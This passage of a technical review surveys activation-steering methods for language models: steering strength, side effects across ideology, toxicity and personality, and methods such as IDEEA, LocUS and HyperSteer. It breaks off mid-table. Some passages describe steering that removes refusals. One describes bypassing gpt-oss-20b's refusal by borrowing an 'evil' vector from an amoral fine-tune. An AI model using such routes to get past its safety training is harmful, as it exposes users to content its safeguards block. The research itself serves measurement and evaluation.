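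Theory can narrow the range of strengths to try. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has been perfect. As the strength rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a peak and then falls. Tokens for the target concept peak later than the others, so there is a useful range in which they become more likely while the others become less likely. At very high strengths, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the model predicts the same few tokens whatever the prompt. For an "evil" vector, the most likely tokens in real models included "murderous" and "terror".

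Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived that, for small strengths, the rise in cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. They conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This follows in their theory from assuming perfect training, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse. But the real models they tested showed the same U-shaped curve on a million tokens of web text.

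One recommended approach is to find the strength at which the output degenerates, then search below it for the strongest effect within a fixed limit on quality loss. The best strength varies from prompt to prompt, so any single setting is a compromise.

### Why the curve turns down

A judge's score for "right-wing" can fall at high strengths because the model has become less right-wing or because it has stopped making sense. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the two. Preference is the model's tendency towards one pole, and utility is its ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. They measure both with a pair of prewritten answers to the same question. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

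$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

Suppose a model gives a right-wing answer about tax a probability of 0.01 and a left-wing one 0.03. Its preference for the right is $\log(1/3) = -1.1$. If steering swaps the two probabilities, preference rises to 1.1 and utility stays the same. Stronger steering might reduce the right-wing answer's probability to 0.0003 and the left-wing one's to 0.00001. Preference is then 3.4, but the combined probability of the two answers has fallen by over 99%.

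That probability may have gone to nonsense, which is what a drop in utility is taken to mean, or to a sensible right-wing answer worded differently. Utility would fall by the same amount either way, so the score is worth checking against text that the model writes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's normal activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible activations. The later layers learned to process activations near that surface. A steering vector moves the activation in a straight line, so a large push takes it off the surface, and the later layers handle it badly. Let $D(m)$, between 0 and 1, stand for how well they cope at strength $m$. Then

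$$\text{preference} = (am + b)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = d\,D(m) + e,$$

where the letters $a$ to $e$ are constants. The term $am$ grows with the strength while $D(m)$ eventually shrinks. As an invented example, let $a = 1$, $b = c = 0$ and $D(m) = 1/(1 + m^2/16)$.

| Strength | $D(m)$ | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
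| 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

A strength of 4 has the largest effect on preference, but validity, $D(m)$, is only 0.50. A strength of 2 gives 80% of that effect and keeps $D(m)$ at 0.80. A strength of 8 gives the same preference as 2, with a quarter of the validity.

Xu and colleagues tested steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct changes to an MLP matrix in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, targeting psychopathy, power-seeking and ten general concepts. All three interventions produced similar curves. Preference rose linearly with steering strength, then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The same sweep procedure can therefore be used for interventions on activations and on weights.

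The formulas fitted most of the curves closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95. This is weaker evidence for the manifold itself, because the full version has a separate decay curve for each sign and nine adjustable constants for preference, enough to fit many smooth curves.

They also trained interventions to raise preference while keeping both prewritten answers probable, a method they call SPLIT. For vectors in Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combination of concept, relevance and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method and 1.06 for the difference of means. For adapters and weight changes in Gemma, the earlier method scored slightly higher.

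Tuning the strength can't help much when the vector hardly affects the target. On the psychopathy test in Gemma, for example, the difference-of-means vector reached only 53% accuracy, compared with 50% without steering and 97% to 99% for trained vectors.

### SteerScope: 23 methods and 15 measures

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) is the broadest comparison of steering methods. It introduces SteerScope, which covers 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen of the methods change activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning. The targets are 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features, each with 72 pairs of contrasting answers.

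One of the 15 measures is the target: a judge, GPT-4o mini, rates from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics and obeying exact formatting instructions
- belief in common misconceptions
- social bias, in questions with and without enough information to answer
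- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

The remaining three cover how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs and how much it depends on which examples the researcher picks.

The researchers tested every adjustable method at a range of strengths and averaged the eleven side effects, each expressed as a share of its scale. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt while keeping the average side effect as low. A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer from the effect of a prompt and adjusts the strength for each token, came closest. At the strength that worked best overall, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

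The table shows selected results for Gemma 2 9B on 50 concepts, with each method at its best strength. The three scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column covers Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 86% |
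| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 96% |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 76% |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 70% |
| LoRA adapter | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | – |

Some methods are stronger than the prompt, but none beats it on both measures at once. The prompt's wording matters a great deal. The fixed sentence tells the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense, which makes its answers less relevant.

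FLAS does worse here than in Jin and colleagues' tests, probably because SteerScope has only 500 training concepts. In their tests, FLAS needed far more concepts than that to beat prompting.

The main result hardly depends on weighting the side effects equally. The researchers tried a million random weightings, and no other method beat the prompt in more than 99.8% of them for both models. When the weightings put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore reach a different conclusion. The average can also hide serious damage, since a fall of 66 points on each of two tests and none on the other nine would average only 0.12.

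Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. At low strengths, though, some vectors slightly improved the smaller model's MMLU score, and reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. These small effects therefore depend on what the vector represents, not just on the fact that the model was disturbed.

Trained methods mostly had better trade-offs than methods that average activations, but some needed more data. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference of means kept much of its effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA did not. In the smaller model, the difference of means with 24 examples gained only 0.03 points on the combined score, less than its typical variation between random sets of examples.

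Side effects were also larger in other languages, even where the concept came through as strongly as in English. In the smaller model, steering with the difference of means lowered relevance by 0.27 points in English and by an average of 0.61 in the other four languages. A strength chosen by testing only in English can therefore be too high for users of other languages.

#### What limits the comparison

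Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and both versions are small by current standards. Newer models follow instructions better, which could increase the prompt's advantage over the vector, but they may also not follow some instructions where a vector would still work.

The concepts tested are a bigger limitation for ideology, toxicity and personality. The judge scores answers on whether a concept is present, and the prompts tell the model to include that concept, which gives prompting an unusually direct way to score well. The score also doesn't measure which side an answer takes. The comparison leaves out hostile users and long conversations, where prompts can lose their effect.

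The suite applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Trying other layers might have improved some of their results. The suite tested each weight method at only one strength, and it does not include TFTV, ProFS or Model Surgery.

### When steering one behaviour moves another

SteerScope measures social bias and safety but not political leaning or personality. Siu and colleagues did include politics, in a test of five activation methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less social bias. They then measured everything else across 18 datasets, and summarised the unintended changes as

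$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring means that unintended improvements count as much as declines.

The political test used the TwinViews pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' answers by as much as 25% to the right and 28% to the left, although it was not meant to change their politics. Steering against contradictions of the supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B left and Llama 3.1 8B right, so the result for one model would have been a poor predictor of the result for the other.

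Removing refusals had equally uneven effects on toxicity. Llama became much more likely to agree with toxic statements about minorities, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. The largest side effects were on social behaviours such as flattering the user, where scores fell by up to 76%. Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, so a researcher who ran only reasoning tests would have missed nearly all of these effects.

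Side effects depend on the method used to compute the vector as well as on the model. In Llama, two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination had opposite effects on another kind. Anyone who changes the method should repeat the side-effect tests, even if the target score stays the same.

Dropping the KL floor often more than doubled entanglement. An alternative is to steer only when the prompt's activations resemble those of prompts that need steering. For refusals, this was as effective as steering without a floor and caused about as little entanglement as steering with one. It worked poorly for social bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts. Conditional steering probably suits politics better than personality, which should show in every answer.

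### The same axis under different personas

The system prompt can change what a vector does. In *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, such as good and bad, soft and hard, or feminine and masculine. They computed the axes separately under different system prompts, including "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and its conservative Republican counterpart.

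Without a system prompt, the liberal-conservative axis in Llama 3.1 8B was almost perpendicular to the good-bad axis. "Liberal" pointed partly towards "good" under the liberal persona (cosine similarity 0.39), and "conservative" pointed partly towards "good" under the conservative persona (0.47). The differences between the two personas were similar in eight models, and they resembled the differences between simpler language models trained on liberal texts and those trained on conservative texts.

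Kozlowski and colleagues then pushed the activations along one axis while the model rated 1,000 common words on another. For example, they steered from soft to hard while the model chose between "good" and "bad". Across all 1,056 combinations, the similarity between two axes predicted how far steering on one would shift ratings on the other. Similarities computed under the same persona predicted best, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one. Similarities computed under the opposite persona gave correlations of 0.44 and 0.57.

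Cosine similarities are therefore a quick first check for spillover, provided the researcher computes them with the system prompt that users will get, but they don't replace a behavioural test. The ratings were single words, and the steering came just before the model chose one, so effects on longer answers could differ.

The same experiment gives a reason not to measure side effects with probes inside the steered model. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial examples, and these still classified most ordinary truths and moral judgements correctly under either persona. But on disputed conservative moral positions, the median probability the probes assigned to "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. A truthfulness probe could likewise show a change in honesty after political steering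 when only the model's politics had changed.

### Emotions, personality and social bias

Steering a model's emotional tone can also shift its political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along emotion vectors while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones moved them to the right. But the ranking of parties stayed the same under all 84 steering conditions, so an audit that recorded only the best-matching party would have missed these shifts.

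This result comes from one model. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave fixed answers to 89% and 95% of the questions, too many for a useful test. Not every vector has political side effects, since one that contrasts duty-based with outcome-based moral reasoning changed Mistral's moral reasoning but not its political answers. Still, neuroticism involves negative emotion, so a change in that trait calls for testing the model's political answers policy by policy.

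Making a model kinder does not necessarily make it fairer. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether it does by prompting GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 for high and low levels of each HEXACO trait. They separate a change in tone from a change in how a model treats groups relative to each other. For example, if a persona raises the average sentiment of texts about two groups from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.7, the model sounds kinder about both, but the gap is still 0.2.

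The personas changed the tone but didn't reliably narrow the gaps. They also failed to remove bias from the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that lack the information needed to answer them. A score of 100 on these questions means the model always picks the stereotyped answer. Without a persona, GPT-4o mini scored 0 for gender, race and sexual orientation but 70 for physical appearance. Across the models, high scores stayed high under the personas and often rose, especially with low honesty-humility. The scores Feng and colleagues report are all multiples of about 3.3, which suggests about 30 questions per category, so small changes may be noise.

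Changing one trait also changed the others, often in ways that human psychology would not predict. Feng and colleagues measured how much each trait typically differs when another does in a sample of 25,914 people, and compared this with the models' shifts. The average error for GPT-4o mini was 0.34 when prompts lowered a trait and 0.69 when they raised one, compared with 0.30 and 0.37 for DeepSeek. Researchers can therefore use known correlations between human traits to decide which side effects to measure, but they still need to measure them.

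### Finding side effects that nobody listed

The tests so far check only for side effects that someone anticipated. Adarsh and colleagues instead had an LLM judge compare steered and unsteered answers and name any differences in how they were written. From 288 pairs, the judge named 1,028 differences, many of them duplicates, which a person merged into 26 properties. The judge then scored each property as absent, moderate or strong. Its scores agreed well enough with a human annotator's on 15 properties, including formality, reasoning depth, ambiguity and use of evidence, and the researchers kept those.

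They applied this to three models and 11 steered behaviours, including conscientiousness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Steered answers were typically more ambiguous and contradictory, and used more metaphors. In one example, steering changed the model's choice as intended but also made its reasoning shallower. Perplexity would have been a poor substitute for these scores, since its correlation with them never exceeded 0.38.

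Some of the changes are reversible. Adarsh and colleagues computed a second vector for a property such as formality or reasoning depth and added it during steering to push the property back. This reversed about 78% of the shifts and kept the intended behaviour in about 93% of answers.

Both figures may overstate how well the second vector works. The researchers chose answers that had swung from one extreme of the scale to the other, and almost any further disturbance could move some of those back, so a random second vector would be a good control. They also counted the behaviour as kept if the model still preferred the same option, however slightly. The second vector is also a steering vector, so it can have side effects of its own.

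The discovery step doesn't require knowing which axis was steered, so it can follow any intervention. For ideology, the judge should see the changes from steering both left and right. If answers become vaguer in both directions, the steering itself is probably the cause, but if they do so in only one, the contrast data are worth rechecking.

### What to test after moving each axis

Whether the target is ideology, toxicity or personality, the tests should use the final system prompt and cover knowledge, multi-step mathematics and every language that users will write in. Repeating them with a random vector of the same size, or an adapter trained on neutral data, shows how much of any change comes from intervening at all rather than from steering that trait.

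| Axis moved | What to test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Economic and social positions separately, with reworded questions | The model scores as centrist because its answers no longer depend on the questions |
| Ideology | Tone and sources in free answers to calm questions | Answers from one side become insulting or cite invented studies |
| Toxicity | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary questions about minorities | The model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program, or avoids naming a group |
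| Toxicity | Individual policy questions | A model that has only become more polite on paper has also moved left or right |
| Personality | A task with real choices | The model calls itself cautious but takes more risks |
| Personality | The other traits, flattery and harmful requests | A more agreeable model endorses false claims, or a less agreeable one helps with a crime |
| Personality | Policy questions, and differences in tone between social groups | A gloomier model moves right, or a warmer one still describes some groups less favourably |

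## Testing one procedure on several axes

Researchers usually develop and test a steering method on one kind of behaviour, so a good result on toxicity is little evidence that the method will work on politics. TFTV changed several traits with one formula but was not tested on political leaning. A few other studies have tested one method on several axes, and one covers politics, toxicity and social behaviour in the same model.

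### IDEEA: several directions for one axis

A difference of means gives the same direction for every prompt. But left-wing and right-wing texts about tax may differ in one way inside the model, and texts about immigration in another, so the average may suit neither topic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, compute several directions for the same axis and choose among them as the model writes. Like inference-time intervention, IDEEA steers the attention heads with the most accurate probes. It adds three steps for each head:

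1. **Clustering.** Divide the activations for each pole into $n$ groups of nearby points, where $n$ is between 2 and 6 and is the same for both poles.
2. **Matching.** Pair each group at one pole with a group at the other. Subtracting the centres of two paired groups gives a direction. Of the $n!$ possible pairings, keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity.
3. **Choice.** For each new token, pick one of the $n$ directions.

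The last step can use either of two rules. "Nearest-cluster" finds the group centre closest to the current activation and uses that group's direction. "Min-perp" picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so that the push changes the activation's direction as little as possible. Taken literally, this rule would also allow a push directly opposite to the activation, since that has no perpendicular component either.

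In an invented example, a head's activations for left-wing texts centre on (0, 0) for tax and (4, 0) for immigration, and those for right-wing texts centre on (1, 2) and (4, 3). Pairing the groups by topic gives the directions (1, 2) and (0, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.89. The other pairing gives (4, 3) and (−3, 2), whose similarity is −0.33, so IDEEA pairs the groups by topic without topic labels. For a new activation of (3, 1), the nearest centre is (4, 0), so nearest-cluster uses (0, 3). Min-perp uses (1, 2), which is closer in angle to (3, 1).

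#### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested both rules on Llama 3 8B against four other methods that need no training for a new axis. The truthfulness score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. For social behaviour, the model split money with an anonymous partner, and the score measures how closely its splits fit each trait, averaged here over four traits. The political score is the share of left-leaning TwinViews statements that the model followed with a right-leaning one. The toxicity score is the share of answers to TET prompts that were safe.

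| Method | Truthfulness | Social behaviour | Politics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.740 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.711 | 0.511 | 0.366 | 0.791 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.722 | 0.511 | 0.456 | 0.773 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.615 | 0.290 | 0.002 | 0.917 |
| Spectral editing | 0.727 | 0.356 | 0.124 | 0.787 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 0.815 | 0.540 | 0.506 | 0.789 |
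| IDEEA, nearest-cluster | 0.747 | 0.548 | 0.462 | 0.847 |

IDEEA comes first on three of the four tasks, but some of its leads are small. In politics, nearest-cluster ties with the ordinary difference of means, and min-perp's lead of 0.05 is smaller than the variation between test splits (a standard deviation of 0.08). The political test also covered steering only from left to right. Whether nearest-cluster or min-perp works better depends on the task, so anyone applying IDEEA to a new axis has to try both.

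The autoencoder feature is an extreme example of a method whose results depend on the axis. It gave the best result on toxicity but did worse than no steering on politics. Steering with a single feature requires finding one that controls the behaviour, and success on one axis doesn't make finding one for another axis more likely.

The toxicity score may reflect refusals more than civility, because the directions came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the judge counted an answer as safe only if it was coherent and declined or redirected the request.

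Wang and colleagues tested truthfulness on six models. Min-perp raised the score by 34% on average, compared with 17% for spectral editing, which keeps or removes whole groups of directions. Most of this lead comes from Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled the score from 0.279 to 0.572. On the other five models, spectral editing raised the score by 21% on average and min-perp by 20%.

The money-splitting game is a useful test because it measures choices. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors from personality descriptions changed what models reported about themselves but not how they behaved. Here, Llama wrote the contrast data by answering questions such as whether to lend its notes to students competing for the same scholarship, once as a competitive person and once as a cooperative one. These answers contain decisions, which may be why the vectors also affected choices in the game.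 A prompt that only named the trait scored 0.529, about as well as IDEEA, and one that stated the decision rule scored 0.733. Wang and colleagues treat the second prompt as an artificial upper bound because it reveals the scoring criterion, but a developer who wants the behaviour could still use it.

IDEEA takes little compute to set up. Collecting the activations for a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes on one GPU, and the clustering and matching ran on a CPU. The numbers of heads and groups and the strength still required a search for each task. The study did not include tests of general knowledge, mathematics or perplexity.

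### LocUS: steering through the vocabulary

IDEEA selects heads by probe accuracy, which measures how well a trait can be predicted from a head's activations but not whether the head affects the model's output. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) found that steering heads chosen this way can increase toxicity when the aim is to reduce it. Inference-time intervention, which also selects heads by probe accuracy, raised DeepSeek 7B's toxicity rate from 24% to 33%.

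Their own method, LocUS, looks for heads that write the relevant words. Every token in a model's vocabulary has a vector, and the token becomes more likely when the final residual stream points along it. A head that adds to the stream along the vector for "idiot" therefore makes that word more likely. LocUS uses these vectors in three steps:

1. **Find the words.** For a word that makes up a share $p$ of the toxic texts and $q$ of the civil ones, compute $p\log(p/q)$. Do the same with the two sets swapped, and keep the 70 highest-scoring words for each side.
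2. **Select the heads.** Approximate each head's output by a combination of at most 50 of these word vectors, using the same words for every text. Keep the heads where this explains unusually much of the output, at least two standard deviations above the average head.
3. **Restrict the push.** Compute the difference of means in each selected head, but keep only the part that lies along 20 word directions chosen for that head. The rest of the head's 128 dimensions stay untouched.

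If the difference of means were (3, 4, 0) and the word directions covered only the first and third coordinates, LocUS would push along (3, 0, 0). The 4 could have come from text length or some other confound.

This removes confounds only if they don't show up in the vocabulary. In the earlier example of angry right-wing posts about tax, swear words would be much more common on the right, so they would enter the word list and LocUS would keep the anger. The same happened when Tallini and colleagues used film reviews to steer sentiment. One of the strongest heads in DeepSeek was associated with "terrible", "great" and "wonderful", but another with "film", "movie" and "series". Unlike an ordinary steering vector, though, the word list can be read by a person, who can delete words from it. Tallini and colleagues suggest removing words for demographic groups from a toxicity list, but leave testing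 this to future work.

#### Large cuts in toxicity, at a cost in fluency

The table compares LocUS with a difference of means applied at every layer. Lower scores are better on every measure. The toxicity and positive-sentiment scores are shares of the model's outputs, and a judge rated sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Target and model | Unsteered | Difference of means | LocUS | Perplexity, in the same order |
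|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 7.2 / 8.2 / 8.2 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek 7B | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 10.7 / 12.0 / 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 9.4 / 11.2 / 14.3 |
| Positive sentiment, Mistral 7B | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.009 | 6.8 / 6.9 / 11.6 |
| Positive sentiment, DeepSeek 7B | 0.658 | 0.365 | 0.007 | 8.3 / 8.4 / 13.8 |
| Positive sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.119 | 8.5 / 8.6 / 13.6 |
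| Sycophancy, Mistral 7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 7.2 / 7.4 / 8.7 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek 7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 14.9 | 10.7 / 11.4 / 20.4 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 9.4 / 9.5 / 11.4 |

LocUS cut toxicity by 85% to 92% and lowered MMLU by less than one point in every row, but it made the text less fluent, nearly doubling perplexity in the worst case. Tallini and colleagues used separate validation data to choose each steering strength. They always took the one with the lowest target score among those that at most doubled perplexity and kept at least 99% of the MMLU score. Raising the strength reduced knowledge with the difference of means and fluency with LocUS. The strict limit on MMLU and the loose one on perplexity therefore favour LocUS, and a developer who cared more about fluent text might prefer the difference of means, which is simpler.

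Neither the difference of means nor any LocUS variant noticeably changed Llama's sycophancy at any strength, possibly because flattery has no fixed vocabulary, since the model may only need to agree with whatever the user said. Tallini and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. But the unrestricted difference of means also failed, and LocUS did reduce sycophancy in DeepSeek. Perin and colleagues also reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B, with both ordinary steering and TFTV. They computed their vectors from activations over the model's answers, whereas Tallini and colleagues averaged over the prompt, which may explain the different results.

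The same classifier labelled the contrast data and scored the steered answers, which weakens the toxicity result. Tallini and colleagues largely addressed this weakness in a second experiment, where they fitted the whole method on human-labelled Jigsaw comments and still reduced toxicity on the TET prompts by 75% to 99%. The method also scaled to a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters, where steering 166 of 6,080 heads reduced the toxicity rate from 29% to zero.

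LocUS requires fewer choices than IDEEA for a new axis. It uses one rule to find the words and another to pick the heads, so only the overall strength needs a search. In about a third of the cases, overly general words were also removed by hand. Politics would be an interesting test, since the left says "undocumented migrants" where the right says "illegal immigrants". LocUS could probably make a model use one side's terms without necessarily changing which policy it supports.

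### Reusing an autoencoder

In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and used it to steer sentiment, toxicity, stance and politeness. Training took 30 hours on a consumer graphics card. For each axis, their method, NeuroSteer, counts how often each feature is active in texts from the two poles, then amplifies the features with the largest difference. About 150 features worked well in the sentiment experiments. Choosing many features by a rule avoids having to find a single good one by hand.

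On RealToxicityPrompts, steering reduced the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 52% to 0.8%. On the other axes, the effect depended on the direction of steering. The share of impolite continuations after a polite opening rose from 5% to 52%, but the share of polite continuations after an impolite opening rose only from 5% to 27%. In the stance test, steering towards disagreement raised the share of disagreeing continuations from 23% to 66%, and steering towards agreement raised the share of agreeing ones from 39% to 69%. A method can therefore work well in one direction and poorly in the other, and an average over both would hide this.

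The useful strengths differed widely: 0.1 for toxicity, up to 0.3 for stance and politeness, and up to 3 for negative sentiment. Nearly all the results come from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the share of positive continuations after negative prompts from 41% to 74%, compared with 98% or more for GPT-2 at moderate strengths. In a test of caution on Gemma with only 20 prompts, steering lowered the refusal rate from 75% to 40%.

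### Building the contrast from a model's mistakes

Creating new contrast data is often the most laborious part of moving to another axis. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automates this step for any multiple-choice dataset with an answer key. In one version, the model first answers the questions. For each one it gets wrong, the positive text is the question with the correct answer, and the negative text is the same question with the model's answer. If the model answered "London" when asked for the capital of France, the pair would be the question followed by "Paris" and the question followed by "London". The steering vector is the usual difference of means, and a program searches for the best layer and strength. A complete run took under two minutes.

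Cui and Chen tried this on 18 tasks with three models. The versions that learn from the model's own answers raised accuracy by 10.1% on ten tests of social bias, 5.2% on three tests of moral judgement, and 34.8% on two tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. They brought no reliable gain on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. This would make sense if steering can make a model favour a kind of answer it already represents but can't supply facts or reasoning the model lacks.

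The automatic search optimized only for the target, so it did not avoid strengths that reduced general ability. On sycophancy it went to strengths as high as 32, and MMLU fell by 21 percentage points on average. Cui and Chen recommend a middle layer and a strength of about 1 as defaults, which would remove the need for a search. If the best strength varies as much between axes as it did for NeuroSteer, requiring the search to keep utility above a minimum would be safer.

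Questions about politics and personality have no correct answers, but a researcher could write an answer key for a conservative or an introvert and treat every other answer as a mistake. This would make it easy to move a questionnaire score. Whether it would also change open-ended answers is uncertain, although vectors built from the multiple-choice bias tests still reduced bias somewhat when Cui and Chen removed the answer options.

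### An audit of 53 traits

The studies so far cover a few axes each, and their authors may have chosen those axes because steering works on them. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the persona-vectors recipe to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The list includes the Big Five, impoliteness and anger, as well as traits of therapists, primary-school teachers and AI agents, but not political leaning.

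Steering strengths ranged from 0 to 2.5 at several layers, and gpt-oss-20b scored the answers from 0 to 100. A trait counts as natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds at most 10 points. It counts as steerable if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It counts as intractable if the score starts low and barely changes, or if the procedure can't produce a steering vector.

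| Group | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General personality and style | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| AI agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering increased exaggerated and undesirable styles the most. Hyperbole rose most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss. The next largest gains in Qwen were in impoliteness (41), rigidly following a checklist (39) and hallucination (39), and in gpt-oss they were in playfulness (40), excessive validation (35) and sycophancy (33). Respectfulness and keeping the peace stayed the same or fell slightly. In gpt-oss, steering towards emotional steadiness lowered it by 15 points, and steering towards humour lowered humour by 27.

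Zeng and colleagues attribute this to training, which has already made models helpful, calm and competent, so steering mainly amplifies departures from those defaults. Part of the difference comes from the scoring scale, since a model that scores 95 for respectfulness can gain at most 5 points, while one that scores 5 for hyperbole can gain 95. Exaggeration also appears in nearly every sentence, so an LLM judge can easily detect it. The audit did not systematically test negative strengths, and some of the "natural" traits might be easy to reduce. This gap matters for a personality axis with two useful ends, where reducing a trait is as important as increasing it.

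Steering made Qwen much ruder in its answers to everyday questions, whereas Braun and colleagues could hardly make summaries toxic with the same kind of vector. This fits the suggestion that summaries give a model little occasion to be abusive, though the models and judges also differed. Neuroticism was among the easier traits to raise in Qwen, although it was hard to steer in some smaller models.

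#### When a model refuses to supply the data

The recipe failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues took a vector from a version that somebody had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 62, although individual answers varied enormously and some still ended in refusals. In those cases, the model's written reasoning started to move towards harmful content, then returned to the safety policy. "Intractable" can therefore mean that the recipe could not collect its data, even though the model can be steered. Refusals cause the same problem for toxicity, so a vector from a less restricted relative of the model may work there too.

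#### Sharing a layer and combining traits

The best layers clustered tightly within each model, most often at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss. One layer per model may therefore be good enough for many traits.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen towards two general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both dropped by more than 20 points in the remaining 40. All 40 combined two steerable traits, such as anger and evil. Each vector had the maximum strength of 2.5, so some pairs may have failed because the combined steering was too strong. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that averaging vectors of equal length worked best for combining traits, but that control and coherence still declined with each added trait. The strength may also need retuning whenever the number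 of traits changes.

A full test took roughly 10 to 13 GPU-hours per trait, so Zeng and colleagues propose scoring the unsteered model on 20 to 40 prompts instead and calling a trait natural if the score reaches 70. This shortcut gave the same label as the full test for 92% of traits in Qwen and 88% in gpt-oss. Some of this agreement is expected, because the cutoff of 70 is also part of the definition of a natural trait. The shortcut is still useful for finding traits whose scores have little room to rise, and it takes little compute.

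### HyperSteer: a vector from a description

HyperSteer requires the least work for each new axis, because the user supplies only a description. Its editor, a shortened copy of the model it steers, takes the description as input and, at each of its layers, also takes in the steered model's activations for the user's prompt. A small final network turns the result into a vector, which is added to the steered model's residual stream at layer 20. Like IDEEA, HyperSteer can therefore use different vectors for the same trait for different prompts, but it computes a new vector, whereas IDEEA picks from a short list.

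Sun and colleagues trained the editor on about 16,000 descriptions, each with dozens of prompts and answers that show the concept. Training changed only the editor, which learned to produce vectors that make those answers more likely. They then tested it on 500 descriptions not used in training. The scores run from 0 to 2.

| Information the editor receives | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
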